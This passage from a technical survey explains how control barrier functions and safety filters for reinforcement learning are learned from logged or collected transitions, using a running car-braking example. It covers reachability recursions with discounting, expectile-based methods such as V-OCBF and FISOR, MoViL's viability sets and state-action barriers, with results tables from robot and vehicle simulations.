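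Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so Ma and colleagues train the policy and the index together. A third network sets a penalty weight for each state, and the weight grows where the policy keeps breaking the condition. The policy changes fastest, then the weights, then the index, so the policy has time to adapt to each index. They prove that the three converge to a local optimum.

In Safety Gym, this was the only method Ma and colleagues tested that reached zero violations in every environment. A hand-tuned index failed when the obstacles were larger, and plain distance did worst. In a simple collision-avoidance task, they also computed the largest possible safe set numerically. The hand-tuned index included some states from which a violation was unavoidable. In the three cross-sections they plotted, the learned index excluded all such states, though its safe set was smaller than necessary.

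A fixed log lacks the transitions of the improved policy, and substituting the logged next states would change what the loss measures. The gentle driver always keeps at least v²/3.6 from the wall, so with n = ½ the index stays at or below zero and the loss is zero for every k from 0 to 0.53. That range includes plain distance (k = 0), the true braking distance (k = 0.29) and the driver's own stopping distance (k = 0.53), and the log provides no basis for choosing among them. A log with careless driving near the wall would produce a positive loss, but much of it would be caused by the driver's mistakes.

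### Conditions over several steps

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate*, go back to a neural network for B and train it on transitions that the current policy collects. Their main addition is a loss that covers several steps at once. Applying the one-step condition k times gives

B(x_{t+k}) ≥ (1 − α)ᵏ B(x_t)

where x_t is the state at step t, and a multi-step hinge penalizes trajectories that break this inequality.

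The ten-step loss makes small, repeated errors easier to detect. If B falls slightly too fast, missing the one-step condition by 0.01 at every step, the shortfall after ten steps is 0.065 with α = 0.1. A crash also affects the values of earlier states sooner in training, because the ten-step loss compares a state directly with what happened a second later. With the one-step loss, a low value spreads back one state at a time, through estimates that are themselves still wrong.

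But the result over ten steps varies more from one trajectory to the next, because it depends on ten actions and more chance events. Yang and colleagues describe their loss as balancing this variance against the bias of short steps. They report almost no violations in classic control tasks, robot collision avoidance and simulated driving.

Longer stretches tie the barrier more closely to the policy that produced them, which is harmless if that policy is the one in use. Yang and colleagues collect new transitions with each policy, which a fixed log cannot provide. To improve the policy, they also use importance sampling, which reweights recorded outcomes by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose the same actions. This can adapt a log to a slightly different driver, but not to one who brakes fully if the log contains no full braking, because there is no outcome to reweight.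 The weights can also become extreme over several steps. If the new policy is twice as likely to choose each of ten logged actions, a full correction multiplies that stretch's weight by 1,024.

### A barrier trained on one planner and used on another

*Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026) provides a test of what happens when a filter changes the behaviour that the barrier was trained on. The planner moves a seven-joint robot arm to a target. An encoder compresses the arm's position into a latent state of seven numbers, the planner shifts these numbers step by step towards the target, and a decoder turns them back into joint angles.

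Ravula and Ramesh collected transitions by running a version of the planner that ignored obstacles, and a geometric simulator recorded which states collided. They trained B with the two sign penalties and applied the hinge loss to every transition, including those that enter an obstacle. On such a transition, the sign penalties are zero only if B drops from at least 1 to −1 or lower, but the hinge loss penalizes that drop, so the three penalties can't all be zero.

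At planning time, the planner proposes a step from latent state x to x', and the filter checks whether B(x') ≥ (1 − α)B(x). If not, the filter shifts x' along the gradient of B, far enough to satisfy the inequality under a local linear approximation of B. This requires no dynamics model because the planner chooses the next latent state directly. The driver of a moving car can't do this, because the car's next state depends on physics as well as on how the driver brakes.

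Success in the table means that the arm ended within 10 mm of the target and that an exact geometric check found no collision. Each row gives the results for the best α in 500 trials.

| Obstacle | α | Success | Reached target | No collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 0.20 | 75.6% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| Four possible positions | 0.10 | 83.8% | 93.6% | 89.8% |
| Random position and size | 0.05 | 33.0% | 69.4% | 39.8% |

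With the fixed obstacle, the barrier beat the best of 35 versions of an ordinary collision classifier, which reached 63.6% success. Success depended heavily on α. At α = 0, the filter intervened on 91% of steps and success fell to 46.8% because the arm often got stuck. At α = 1, the arm nearly always reached the target but often hit the obstacle on the way, and success was 58.0%.

With random obstacles, the barrier did far worse than the approach it was meant to replace, the original planner with its classifier, which succeeded in 70.5% of random trials. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the barrier's failure to having too few training scenarios (15,000) for so many different obstacles, and to the filtered planner visiting states that the obstacle-blind planner's transitions don't cover. The average value of B before correction was −0.28, so the planner was often in states that the barrier classified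 as unsafe. The condition is weak in those states. For example, at B = −1 and α = 0.05, the next state's B only has to reach −0.95.

That weak requirement can't be the whole explanation, because at α = 1 the filter requires B ≥ 0 at the next step, however low B is now, and success was still only about 30%. Either B was wrong in those regions or the correction, which has a maximum size, was too small. The change of behaviour isn't a full explanation either, since all three barriers were trained on data from an obstacle-blind planner and two worked fairly well. With one obstacle or four positions, the labelled states probably covered the surroundings well enough for B to be roughly right even where the old planner had never gone. Ravula and Ramesh suggest collecting new transitions with the filtered planner and training again, which would help separate the two causes but requires running that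 planner.

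## How does temporal-difference learning find states from which a violation is unavoidable?

A barrier trained directly on logged transitions reflects the policy that collected them, whereas a CBF depends on the best available action. Temporal-difference learning estimates the best achievable outcome from each state by training that state's estimate towards a target, which combines the constraint at that state with the current estimate at the next one. Over many passes through the log, the effect of a violation spreads back to earlier states, stopping where a better action was still available.

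### The smallest margin of the best drive

The target comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that scores each state by the smallest margin the system will ever have from then on, under the best possible control:

B(x) = max over policies of [min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x_t)], with x_0 = x

The score is below zero for states from which a violation is unavoidable, even while ℓ is still positive, and at least zero for viable states. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter version with a disturbance, such as wind, that always pushes the system in the worst direction.

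For the car, ℓ is the distance d. The best policy is to brake fully, and the distance is then smallest when the car stops, so B = d − v²/12. Full braking follows from taking the maximum over policies, so it doesn't have to be chosen in advance, as it was in the first derivation of this barrier.

The smallest margin from x onwards is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next state onwards. The controller can no longer change the first, so it picks the action that is best for the second:

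B(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of B(x')}

The best action therefore never lowers B. That is more than the discrete-time invariance condition requires, so the true solution is a CBF.

Tayal and colleagues reach the same recursion from continuous time, where the corresponding equation is

min{max over u of ∇B·(f + gu), ℓ − B} = 0

The finite difference (B(x') − B(x))/Δt replaces the rate of change of B. Multiplying this term by Δt doesn't affect whether the smaller of the two terms is zero, so Δt can be removed. The dynamics f and g aren't needed either, because the log contains the next state x'.

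### Constants also solve the recursion

The recursion has many solutions. Any constant c that is no higher than the lowest value of ℓ satisfies it, because min{ℓ(x), c} is then c at every state. If the lowest value is ℓ = −1, at a crash, then B = −1 everywhere is a solution, even though it classifies a parked car as unable to avoid a crash. If the log contains no violations and ℓ never falls below 5 m, a network can fit the log exactly by returning 5 everywhere, including inside the wall.

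If a function B satisfies the recursion at every state, not just the logged ones, it may underestimate the true margin but cannot overestimate it. This is because B never exceeds ℓ, and at each state some action keeps B from falling, so following those actions from x keeps ℓ at or above B(x) forever. The true barrier is the largest solution. A learner can reach it by starting from B = ℓ and applying the recursion repeatedly, since each pass extends the look-ahead by one step. If the learner instead starts from B = −5 everywhere, the recursion leaves B unchanged.

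The usual remedy, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* credits to Fisac and colleagues in 2019, is a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The target becomes

(1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max over u of B(x')}

If two estimates of B differ by at most D, their targets differ by at most γD, which makes the update a contraction. Repeating it shrinks the gap between any two starting estimates toward zero, so there is exactly one solution. A constant B = c no longer solves the equation, because the term (1 − γ)ℓ(x) raises the target above c wherever ℓ(x) is above c.

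### What discounting costs

With discounting, B is no longer the smallest future margin. The target mixes the current margin ℓ(x) with the minimum, and ℓ(x) is never below that minimum, so discounting can only raise B. As a result, some states from which a violation is unavoidable are classified as safe, but no safe state is classified as unsafe.

Suppose ℓ is 1 at every state before a crash that nothing can prevent, and −1 at the crash. One step before the crash, the discounted value is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ. Applying the recursion again gives, for a state k steps away,

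B = 1 − 2γᵏ

With γ = 0.9, the value is −0.06 six steps before the crash and +0.04 seven steps before it. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, a car that crosses the point of no return 1.7 seconds before impact would look safe for more than half of that time. With γ = 0.99, the value is positive only at 69 or more steps before the crash.

The time this covers depends on the length of a step. Tayal and colleagues use γ = 0.99 throughout, which reaches back about half a second on their hopping robot, where a step lasts 0.008 seconds. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot with steps of 0.05 seconds, it reaches back more than three seconds.

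The scale of ℓ also matters. The car at 25 m and 20 m/s crashes on the seventeenth step even under full braking. Suppose ℓ is the distance in metres before the crash and −1 at the crash. The early distances are much larger than 1, so they dominate the average. Even with γ = 0.99, the discounted value at 25 m is about +1.0, which wrongly marks the car as safe. Capping ℓ at 1 m lowers the value to −0.7. Using raw distances in the discounted target may therefore give a much worse boundary than one would expect from the choice of γ.

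Moving γ towards 1 reduces the error but also weakens the contraction that makes training stable. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out this trade-off and measures how the one-step discounted update performs on a simulated humanoid robot. The network had to predict whether the robot, following a given walking policy, would later lose its balance or, in one task, come too close to a moving ball. When γ was raised from 0.9 to 0.99 during training, the network gave warning for only about 22% of the time available before a violation. It rated 49% to 60% of the states that led to a violation as safe.

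Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to one-step updates, which are slow to carry the effect of a fall back to earlier states. They instead draw a random number of steps n, averaging about 100 at the best setting, and use the smallest ℓ over those steps together with the estimate at the end. The share of states wrongly rated safe fell to between 0.2% and 6.5%. On the real robot, it fell from 45% to 20% in the balance task and from 72% to 31% in the ball task.

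Targets this long depend on the actions the recorded policy took. That is harmless here because Chen and colleagues evaluate one fixed policy, but a method that learns the best action has to give up most of the speed that long targets offer.

Another approach changes how the discount enters. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. In discrete time, the version for avoiding danger is roughly

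B(x) = min{ℓ(x), γ · max over u of B(x')}

Multiplying a value by a positive factor γ doesn't change its sign, so a state from which a crash is unavoidable keeps a negative value however far away the crash is. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their update is also a contraction. In the example above, the value k steps before the crash is −γᵏ. But with γ = 0.9, the value fifty steps before the crash is only about −0.005, and a small fitting error could flip its sign.

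An infinite horizon creates another problem for safety filters. If the system can stay safe forever, its discounted margins shrink towards zero, so every viable state has a value of exactly zero. B then has the right sign everywhere, but it is flat inside the safe set, so the filter has no slope to use. A survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls learning a CBF online in this way an open challenge, because no value of γ meets all the requirements at once.

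### Replacing the maximum with an expectile

The recursion still contains a maximum over actions, and searching all actions would favour those whose values the network overestimates. Using only the logged next state avoids this, but with an ordinary squared loss the network learns a barrier for the drivers' average behaviour.

V-OCBF, which Tayal and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, takes a middle course. It keeps the logged next state in the target,

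y = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), B(x')}

and changes the loss. An error counts with weight τ when the target y is above the estimate B(x), and with weight 1 − τ when it is below:

loss = average over logged transitions of w·(y − B(x))², where w = τ if y ≥ B(x), and 1 − τ otherwise

The value that minimizes this loss is the τ-expectile, which equals the mean at τ = 0.5 and approaches the highest target in the data as τ approaches 1. The technique comes from implicit Q-learning, an offline method that uses it to estimate the highest reward among logged actions.

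Suppose that 10% of the logged successors of some state are worth 1.5 and the other 90% are worth −1. The mean is −0.75, so an ordinary loss marks the state as unsafe. The 0.9-expectile m balances the weighted errors on the two sides:

0.9 × 0.1 × (1.5 − m) = 0.1 × 0.9 × (m + 1)

This gives m = 0.25, so the state now counts as safe. At τ = 0.99, m is 1.29.

If one driver in ten braked and the rest coasted, the expectile is right to rate the state safe, because all of them could have braked. But if every driver braked on an icy road and one in ten happened to find a dry patch, the state is very dangerous, and the expectile still rates it safe. V-OCBF cannot distinguish a good choice from good luck, because B depends only on the state and the brake setting does not appear in the loss. Luck includes anything that affects the outcome but is missing from the recorded state, such as the condition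 of the tyres.

Tayal and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prefer an expectile to a strict maximum because a single lucky transition would determine the maximum. A lower τ makes the estimate less sensitive to luck, but also to rare good driving.

### How high should τ be?

Tayal and colleagues used public datasets to test different values of τ on simulated walking, running and hopping robots that must stay below a speed limit. Cost is the number of violations in an episode.

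| τ | Hopper reward | Hopper cost | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97 | 0.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 565 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | 127 | 0.0 | 181 | 0.0 | 640 | 0.0 |
| 0.9 | 770 | 0.0 | 680 | 0.0 | 792 | 0.0 |
| 0.99 | 527 | 0.27 | 583 | 0.05 | 735 | 0.02 |

Moving from the mean to τ = 0.9 raised the hopper's reward eightfold with no violations, which shows that the mean was much more cautious than necessary. At τ = 0.99, violations appeared on all three robots and reward fell. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to chance in the data. The network's own errors could have the same effect, since training can't distinguish a successor state that the network overrates from one reached by luck.

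On the paper's obstacle-avoidance task, by contrast, where the simulated car responds deterministically to steering, the share of safe episodes rose with τ, from 96.5% at 0.5 to 97.7% at 0.9 and 98.3% at 0.99. The gains are small, and the spread between runs is up to a percentage point. The 98.3% figure matches the paper's headline result for this task, although the paper gives τ = 0.9 as the setting for its main experiments.

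In Tayal and colleagues' plots, the unsafe region shrinks as τ rises, although they write that the barrier becomes more conservative in critical areas. The larger safe set led to fewer collisions, perhaps because an unsafe region that is too large leaves the car in states where B is already negative and the filter's guarantee no longer applies.

### The best braking in the log

The recursion can do better than any single driver by combining parts of different drives. Suppose none of the drivers in the log braked harder than 3 m/s², half of what the car can do. One driver braked at 3 m/s² only at high speed and another only at low speed, so neither drive contains a complete stop at that rate. If the second driver's log includes states like those the first driver reached, the recursion can join the two parts and learn that the car can brake at 3 m/s² all the way to a stop.

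With τ close to 1, the learned barrier would then approach B = d − v²/6. At 20 m/s, this barrier requires a distance of 66.7 m from the wall, compared with 111 m for the gentle driver who always brakes at 1.8 m/s² and 33.3 m for the car's true limit. No choice of τ can reduce the requirement from 66.7 m to 33.3 m, because the dataset contains no examples of harder braking. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from the wall, would be classified as unable to avoid a collision, although it could stop with 17 m to spare.

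This error is safe because it only makes the filter intervene earlier than necessary. The filter can still apply full braking if the fitted dynamics indicate that it is needed. A designer who knows that the car can brake harder than the drivers did could correct the barrier by hand, but the value 6 would then have to come from outside the log.

### Accurate values, wrong slopes

Temporal-difference learning compares the value of B at one recorded state with its value at another. V-OCBF's filter relies on the gradient of B, but no term in the loss measures whether that gradient is accurate.

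Suppose the learned barrier for the car is never off by more than 5 cm, which makes it almost perfect as measured by the training loss. Suppose also that the error oscillates with distance, repeating every half metre. The true slope of B with respect to distance is 1, but the learned slope varies between 0.37 and 1.63. For a car approaching at 20 m/s, the filter would estimate that the shrinking distance lowers B at anywhere from about 7 to 33 m/s, although the true rate is 20 m/s.

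The networks in V-OCBF use the ReLU activation function, which makes B piecewise linear, so its slope changes abruptly where two pieces meet. The recursion adds more kinks where the minimum switches from the current margin to a later one. A high share of V-OCBF's episodes were safe with its filter, which suggests that the slopes were good enough in a task with three state variables. This result is weaker evidence for a robot with dozens of state variables, because the slope can be wrong in many more directions.

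Checking the discrete-time condition at a predicted next state could avoid this. The check needs no gradient, but the resulting optimization is generally no longer a QP.

### FISOR separates choice from chance

Zheng and colleagues had already combined the discounted recursion with an expectile two years before V-OCBF. Their method, FISOR, learns two functions instead of one. With positive meaning safe, Q(x, u) estimates the smallest future margin after taking action u in state x, and V(x) estimates the same for the best logged action:

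Q(x, u) is trained towards (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), V(x')}

V(x) is the τ-expectile of Q(x, u) over the logged actions at x

Q is trained with an ordinary squared loss, so it averages over the outcomes that followed the same action. Only V uses the expectile, which is taken across actions. In the icy-road example, every driver braked and the average outcome was −0.75, so Q for braking and V are both −0.75, and the lucky tenth of drivers no longer makes the state look safe.

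Averaging doesn't fully remove the effect of luck, though. If half the outcomes of an action are worth 1.5 and half are worth −1, Q is 0.25, and the state counts as safe despite an even chance of a crash. With few entries per state, the network for Q may also fit individual outcomes instead of averaging them, and the luck in those outcomes then carries over to V.

The benchmark datasets contain only costs, so Zheng and colleagues built ℓ from them, assigning 1 to a state without cost and −25 to a violation. FISOR beat a version based on summed costs, and both started from the same cost flags, so its advantage came from tracking the worst moment and using a value whose sign marks the boundary, not from more informative labels. Zheng and colleagues chose 25 because the method worked best when the average value over the data was near zero, which anyone can check without running the robot.

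FISOR trains a policy instead of a safety filter. Where V is at least zero, the policy imitates logged actions with Q ≥ 0 and favours those with high reward. Where V is negative, it ignores reward and imitates the actions that most reduce the violation. On six navigation tasks, removing this second part raised the average normalized cost from 0.5 to 4.1, probably because the policy often strayed into states rated unsafe and had not learned how to leave them.

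*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses FISOR's two functions, its labels (1 and −25) and its expectile, but changes how the policy learns from them.

### MoViL works with sets instead of values

In November 2026, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called MoViL that drops the discount altogether. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions with longer and longer horizons. Let K₀ be the set of states without a violation. Each later set keeps the states from which some action leads into the previous set:

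Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ from which some action leads to a state in Kₖ

Kₖ then contains the states from which the system can stay safe for at least k more steps. The car at 25 m and 20 m/s belongs to K₁₆ but not to K₁₇, because even full braking ends in a crash on the seventeenth step. Each set is contained in the previous one. Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, the states that remain in every set are exactly the viable ones. This procedure is the undiscounted recursion started from B = ℓ, which leads to the largest solution, except that it keeps only the sign of each value.

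In the offline version, a neural network learns each set from labels computed from the previous set. A logged transition is labeled 1 if it contains no violation and its next state is in the previous set, and 0 otherwise. The labels are always 0 or 1 however long the horizon is, so a crash fifty steps away counts as much as a crash two steps away.

A state may have several logged successors with different labels, so the method also needs a way to approximate the condition that some action leads to a good successor. It weights positive labels by τ = 0.995 in the loss and negative ones by 0.005, so that rare successes have more influence on the network's output. If 10% of the successors are good, the network's ideal output is 0.96. Wang and Zhang then use held-out trajectories to correct for this inflation and estimate the share of good successors, and they keep the state if that share is at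 least 10%.

If the network wrongly removes a viable state, no later round restores it, and its absence may cause the removal of the states that lead to it. Wrongly keeping a state from which a violation is unavoidable is less serious, because a later round can still remove it. MoViL therefore keeps a state in the k-th set, whatever the network's output, if at least k steps without a violation follow it in the log. For the car, any moment followed by thirty steps without a violation would remain through the first thirty rounds.

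A recorded safe stretch proves that the state was safe for that long only if the same actions always have the same results, which Wang and Zhang assume in their proofs. In the icy road example, states from the lucky tenth of the drives would not be removed. The state in the earlier example, with 10% good successors, would also be exactly at the threshold for being kept. MoViL's sets are therefore subject to the same error as V-OCBF's expectile.

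Wang and Zhang tested the sets on a Dubins car with a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve numerically on a fine grid. The log contained 200,000 transitions, with steering commands drawn at random or set to the extremes. They compared MoViL with FISOR on the same log, and with fitted value iteration (FVI), which uses El-Hajj and colleagues' update and the true dynamics. Overlap is the number of states that both the method and the grid solution classify as safe, divided by the number that at least one classifies as safe.

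| Method | Overlap with reference | Doomed states rated safe | Viable states rated unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI, true dynamics | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL matched the reference as closely as a method that knew the dynamics. Its overlap exceeded 99% after eight rounds and levelled off after about ten. This fits the geometry of the task, since a car heading straight for the obstacle can be unable to avoid it for at most about a second, or ten steps, before the collision. The test therefore provides little evidence about horizons of fifty or a hundred steps, where binary labels should help most. The log also made the task easier because it included the extreme steering commands that the car needs to escape.

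FISOR's result may be the most attractive of the three for a safety application, because FISOR never rated a doomed state as safe. MoViL did so for about one doomed state in 240. A designer could probably reduce such errors by raising the 10% threshold and accepting less overlap for MoViL.

### Why was FISOR too cautious?

Wang and Zhang attribute FISOR's result to discounting, which keeps a value of zero from corresponding exactly to the boundary of the viable set. Discounting does have this effect, but it cannot explain the direction of the error, because it only raises the safety value and so by itself would have made the safe set too large. Its effect is also small over such short horizons. With labels of 1 and −1 and FISOR's γ of 0.99, a state ten steps from an unavoidable crash still has a value of −0.81.

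The expectile is a more likely cause. At τ = 0.9 it is well below the maximum, and the shortfall accumulates with each step. Suppose a car near the obstacle needs a hard turn for several steps in a row, and only 20% of the logged actions at each step are hard enough. A successful escape is worth 1 and a failure −1. At the last of these steps, the 0.9-expectile is 0.38. One step earlier, the best available outcome is therefore worth 0.38 instead of 1, and the expectile is −0.04. After only two steps, a viable state has a negative value, as if failure were unavoidable. MoViL prevents this accumulation by resetting the label to 1 after each round, so a state with 20% good successors passes in every round.

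FISOR's labels of 1 and −25 may also make it more cautious. With labels of 1 and −1, the 0.9-expectile is positive if more than 10% of the logged actions lead to safety. With FISOR's labels, that threshold rises to about 74% because the unsafe label is so much larger in magnitude. FISOR also trains two copies of Q and uses the more pessimistic one. Wang and Zhang kept FISOR's published settings. If those settings included the labels, much of the caution would have come from the labels.

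Two other observations support this explanation. Zheng and colleagues found in a small navigation example that a lower τ shrinks the learned safe set, which they considered acceptable because the error is on the safe side. Keswani and colleagues had to exclude log entries in which the state has a negative value but the logged action has a positive one. Such entries could never occur with the true values, because the best action is at least as good as the logged one, but an expectile produces them wherever good actions are too rare to lift V above zero. Running FISOR on the Dubins car with a higher τ, or with labels of 1 and −1, would show how much each contributes.

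MoViL's network outputs a score close to 1 almost everywhere in the viable set and close to 0 outside it. The sharp drop in between makes the boundary accurate, but it also makes the score a poor barrier function, because a filter based on its gradient would have the usual problems of a steep barrier. Instead of using the gradient, Wang and Zhang train another network that takes the state and a proposed action and predicts whether that action leads to a state in the final set.

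## Can actions be filtered at run time without a model?

However accurate a barrier on states is, a filter can't use it to check an action without predicting the next state. For the car at 34 m and 20 m/s, B = d − v²/12 is 0.67, but that value doesn't show whether a brake of 0.2 is enough or the car needs 0.7. A state-action barrier takes both the state and the action as inputs, so the filter can check an action at run time without a prediction.

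### Three conditions

He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, defined such a function by three conditions. With positive meaning safe, Q(x, u) is a state-action barrier for a set of states S if:

1. S is not empty, and ℓ(x) ≥ 0 at every state in S.
2. At every state in S, at least one available action has Q(x, u) ≥ 0.
3. From every state in S, every available action with Q(x, u) ≥ 0 leads to a state in S.

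The filter picks the action u closest to the proposed one, subject to Q(x, u) ≥ 0. If the system starts in S, condition 2 ensures that such an action exists and condition 3 ensures that the next state is also in S, so the same argument applies at every step. The inequality does not involve f, g or the next state, so the filter can check it without a dynamics model.

If a CBF is available, Q(x, u) = B(x') meets all three conditions. For the car at 34 m, this Q is −0.9 for a brake of 0.2 and 0.07 for a brake of 0.7. At 40 m it is 5.1 for a brake of 0.2, so the filter doesn't intervene yet. For earlier and gentler corrections, a designer can use Q(x, u) = B(x') − (1 − α)B(x), which also meets the conditions. With α = 0.1, this Q is −0.9 at 40 m for a brake of 0.2, so the filter intervenes.

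In the 2023 paper, He and colleagues assumed known dynamics. To speed up the discrete-time filter, they restricted Q to a concave quadratic function of u, with coefficients that neural networks compute from x. The permitted actions then form a convex set, which makes the closest one easy to find.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls, using 551 starting states near the edge of the safe set. A controller trained to imitate an optimizing one stayed safe when started from 63.5% of them. An ordinary neural CBF didn't change that figure, while a quadratic Q raised it to 70.1%. Adding a margin for learning errors to the quadratic Q raised it to 100%, at 0.9 milliseconds per action. An unrestricted network for Q with the same margin reached 96.9%, which the paper attributes to a solver that didn't always find the best action.

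### Learning Q from transitions

The 2025 paper by He and colleagues drops the known dynamics. If B(x) is the smallest future margin under the best control, the smallest margin after taking action u is min{ℓ(x), B(x')}. The best action at the next state achieves B(x'), so B(x') equals the maximum of Q(x', u') over u'. Substituting this gives a Bellman equation in Q alone:

Q(x, u) = min{ℓ(x), max over u' of Q(x', u')}

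Like the recursion for states, this one has many solutions. He and colleagues prove that any solution that is at least zero somewhere is a valid state-action barrier, with S the set of states where some action has Q ≥ 0. This holds because the minimum can be non-negative only if ℓ(x) ≥ 0 and some action at x' also has Q ≥ 0, which places x' in S. The true smallest margin is the largest solution, so it has the largest safe set.

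Their temporal-difference loss has a term that favours this solution:

loss = average over transitions of (y − Q(x, u))² − ρQ(x, u), where y = min{ℓ(x), max over u' of Q(x', u')}

The squared term in the loss fits the equation, and the ρ term rewards high values of Q. In the plotted cross-sections, this loss generally produced larger safe sets than a similar method without the ρ term.

The extra term also makes states look safer than they are. If training holds the target y fixed during each update, the loss is minimized at y + ρ/2, and the excess accumulates from step to step. Suppose an unavoidable crash has ℓ = −1 and ρ is 0.1. The fitted value is −0.95 at the crash, −0.90 one step earlier, and zero nineteen steps earlier, where a state that inevitably leads to the crash starts to be classified as safe. A smaller ρ reduces this error but weakens the preference for the largest solution.

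### Learning from an expert or a known barrier

He and colleagues offer another route for cases where a safe controller exists, such as an emergency braking routine. Nobody needs its formula, but someone must be able to run it. From some unknown set of states S₀, it has to keep the system safe and reach a target region within a fixed number of steps. The method learns Q together with a state function b, making b as large as possible on average, subject to:

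b(x) ≤ 0 outside S₀

Q(x, expert's action) ≥ βb(x) in S₀

b(x') ≥ Q(x, u) in S₀, for every action u

Here β is between 0 and 1. The second line ensures that the expert's action passes the filter wherever b ≥ 0. The third keeps an action's Q value from exceeding the value of the state it leads to. The safe set is where b ≥ 0, so it can't extend beyond the states the expert can handle. With the gentle driver as the expert, the filter would allow other ways of driving, but only at distances where a brake of 0.3 still stops the car.

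If someone already has a CBF, B, but no dynamics, the task becomes ordinary regression. For each transition, a network learns to predict min{ℓ(x), B(x')/β} from x and u, where β is the 1 − α of the discrete-time invariance condition. This step suits a fixed log particularly well because the logged next states would take the place of a model. B could be a barrier learned offline by temporal differences.

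### What a learning error costs

A learned Q̂ differs from the true Q, and an error can make the filter reject the only safe action or accept an unsafe one. He and colleagues handle both with a result they call error-to-state safety. For the version learned from a known CBF, suppose that |Q̂ − Q| ≤ ε for every state and action, and that β < 1. The relaxed filter accepts an action if

Q̂(x, u) ≥ −(1 + β)ε/(1 − β)

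It then always has an acceptable action and keeps the system in the slightly enlarged set where B(x) ≥ −2βε/(1 − β).

At any state in the enlarged set, the filter accepts at least one action. Because B is a CBF, some action has a true Q of at least B(x). Its learned value is at most ε lower, so it is at least −2βε/(1 − β) − ε, which is the filter's threshold. Any accepted action also keeps the system in the enlarged set, because its true Q is at least −2ε/(1 − β) and B(x') ≥ βQ(x, u).

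To keep the enlarged set free of violations, the designer has to train B for a stricter constraint, ℓ(x) ≥ 2βε/(1 − β). The expert-guided version has the same relaxation but needs a tightening of 2ε/(1 − β), with ε now bounding how far the learned functions violate the second and third conditions. For ε = 0.1, the formulas give:

| β | Relaxation of the filter | Tightening, known CBF | Tightening, expert-guided |
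|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

If ℓ is a distance in metres, an error of 10 cm reduces clearance by 20 cm at β = 0.5 and by 3.8 m at β = 0.95. A small β means some action can quickly bring the system back when B is slightly negative, so errors don't build up.

Some barriers have no such action. For B = d − v²/12, even full braking only holds B constant, so a car with B = −0.1 can't reach the −0.05 that β = 0.5 requires. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this barrier, even though the barrier is exactly right for the car.

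The version learned by reinforcement learning has no such guarantee. Its target corresponds to β = 1, where the formulas divide by zero. The Bellman update also isn't a contraction without a discount, so nothing bounds the learning error. Adding a discount would change the solution.

### The vehicle simulations

He and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle with four state variables among round obstacles. For the expert-guided version, they used β = 0.1 and found ε = 0.083 on the training samples, which requires a tightening of 0.18; they used 0.2. They also use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from the true one, to conclude that the conditions hold beyond the samples with high confidence. That step is doubtful because the inequality requires samples that were not used in training.

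The main comparison was between the reinforcement learning version, which has no guarantee but a larger safe set, and a filter with a fitted dynamics model and a CBF computed from that model. The table shows the share of 141 starting states from which the vehicle met every constraint. The potential-field controllers steer towards the goal as if it attracted the vehicle, and the learned ones were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

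| Controller | No filter | Fitted-model filter | State-action filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field, ignores obstacles | 58.2% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Potential field, avoids obstacles | 81.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Learned, ignores constraints | 70.9% | 79.4% | 96.5% |
| Learned, penalized for violations | 82.3% | 89.4% | 100% |

The state-action filter was safer in every row and took at most 2.6 milliseconds per action. He and colleagues suggest that the fitted-model filter suffers from errors in both the model and the barrier. A safety margin may explain part of the gap, since they report tightening the constraint by 0.2 for the state-action barriers but mention no such margin for the fitted-model filter.

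The vehicle can also stop within 0.2 seconds from top speed, so few states make failure unavoidable. Most importantly for offline use, the training data were a million state-action pairs drawn uniformly at random, so hard braking and sharp turns were as common as gentle ones.

### Filters from ordinary Q-learning

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn a similar filter if the reward encodes safety. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward between 0 and 1 at each safe step, with higher values further from danger. The penalty for entering the unsafe region at step t is 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor.

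The penalty grows with t to cancel the discounting. The rewards before a crash total at most 1/(1 − γ), and the discounted penalty is at least that large. In theory, the best achievable sum is therefore positive at viable states and negative at doomed ones, however distant the crash. However, the growing penalty makes the training signal very uneven. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 at the start of an episode and about 15,000 after 500 steps, so the method needs a limit on episode length.

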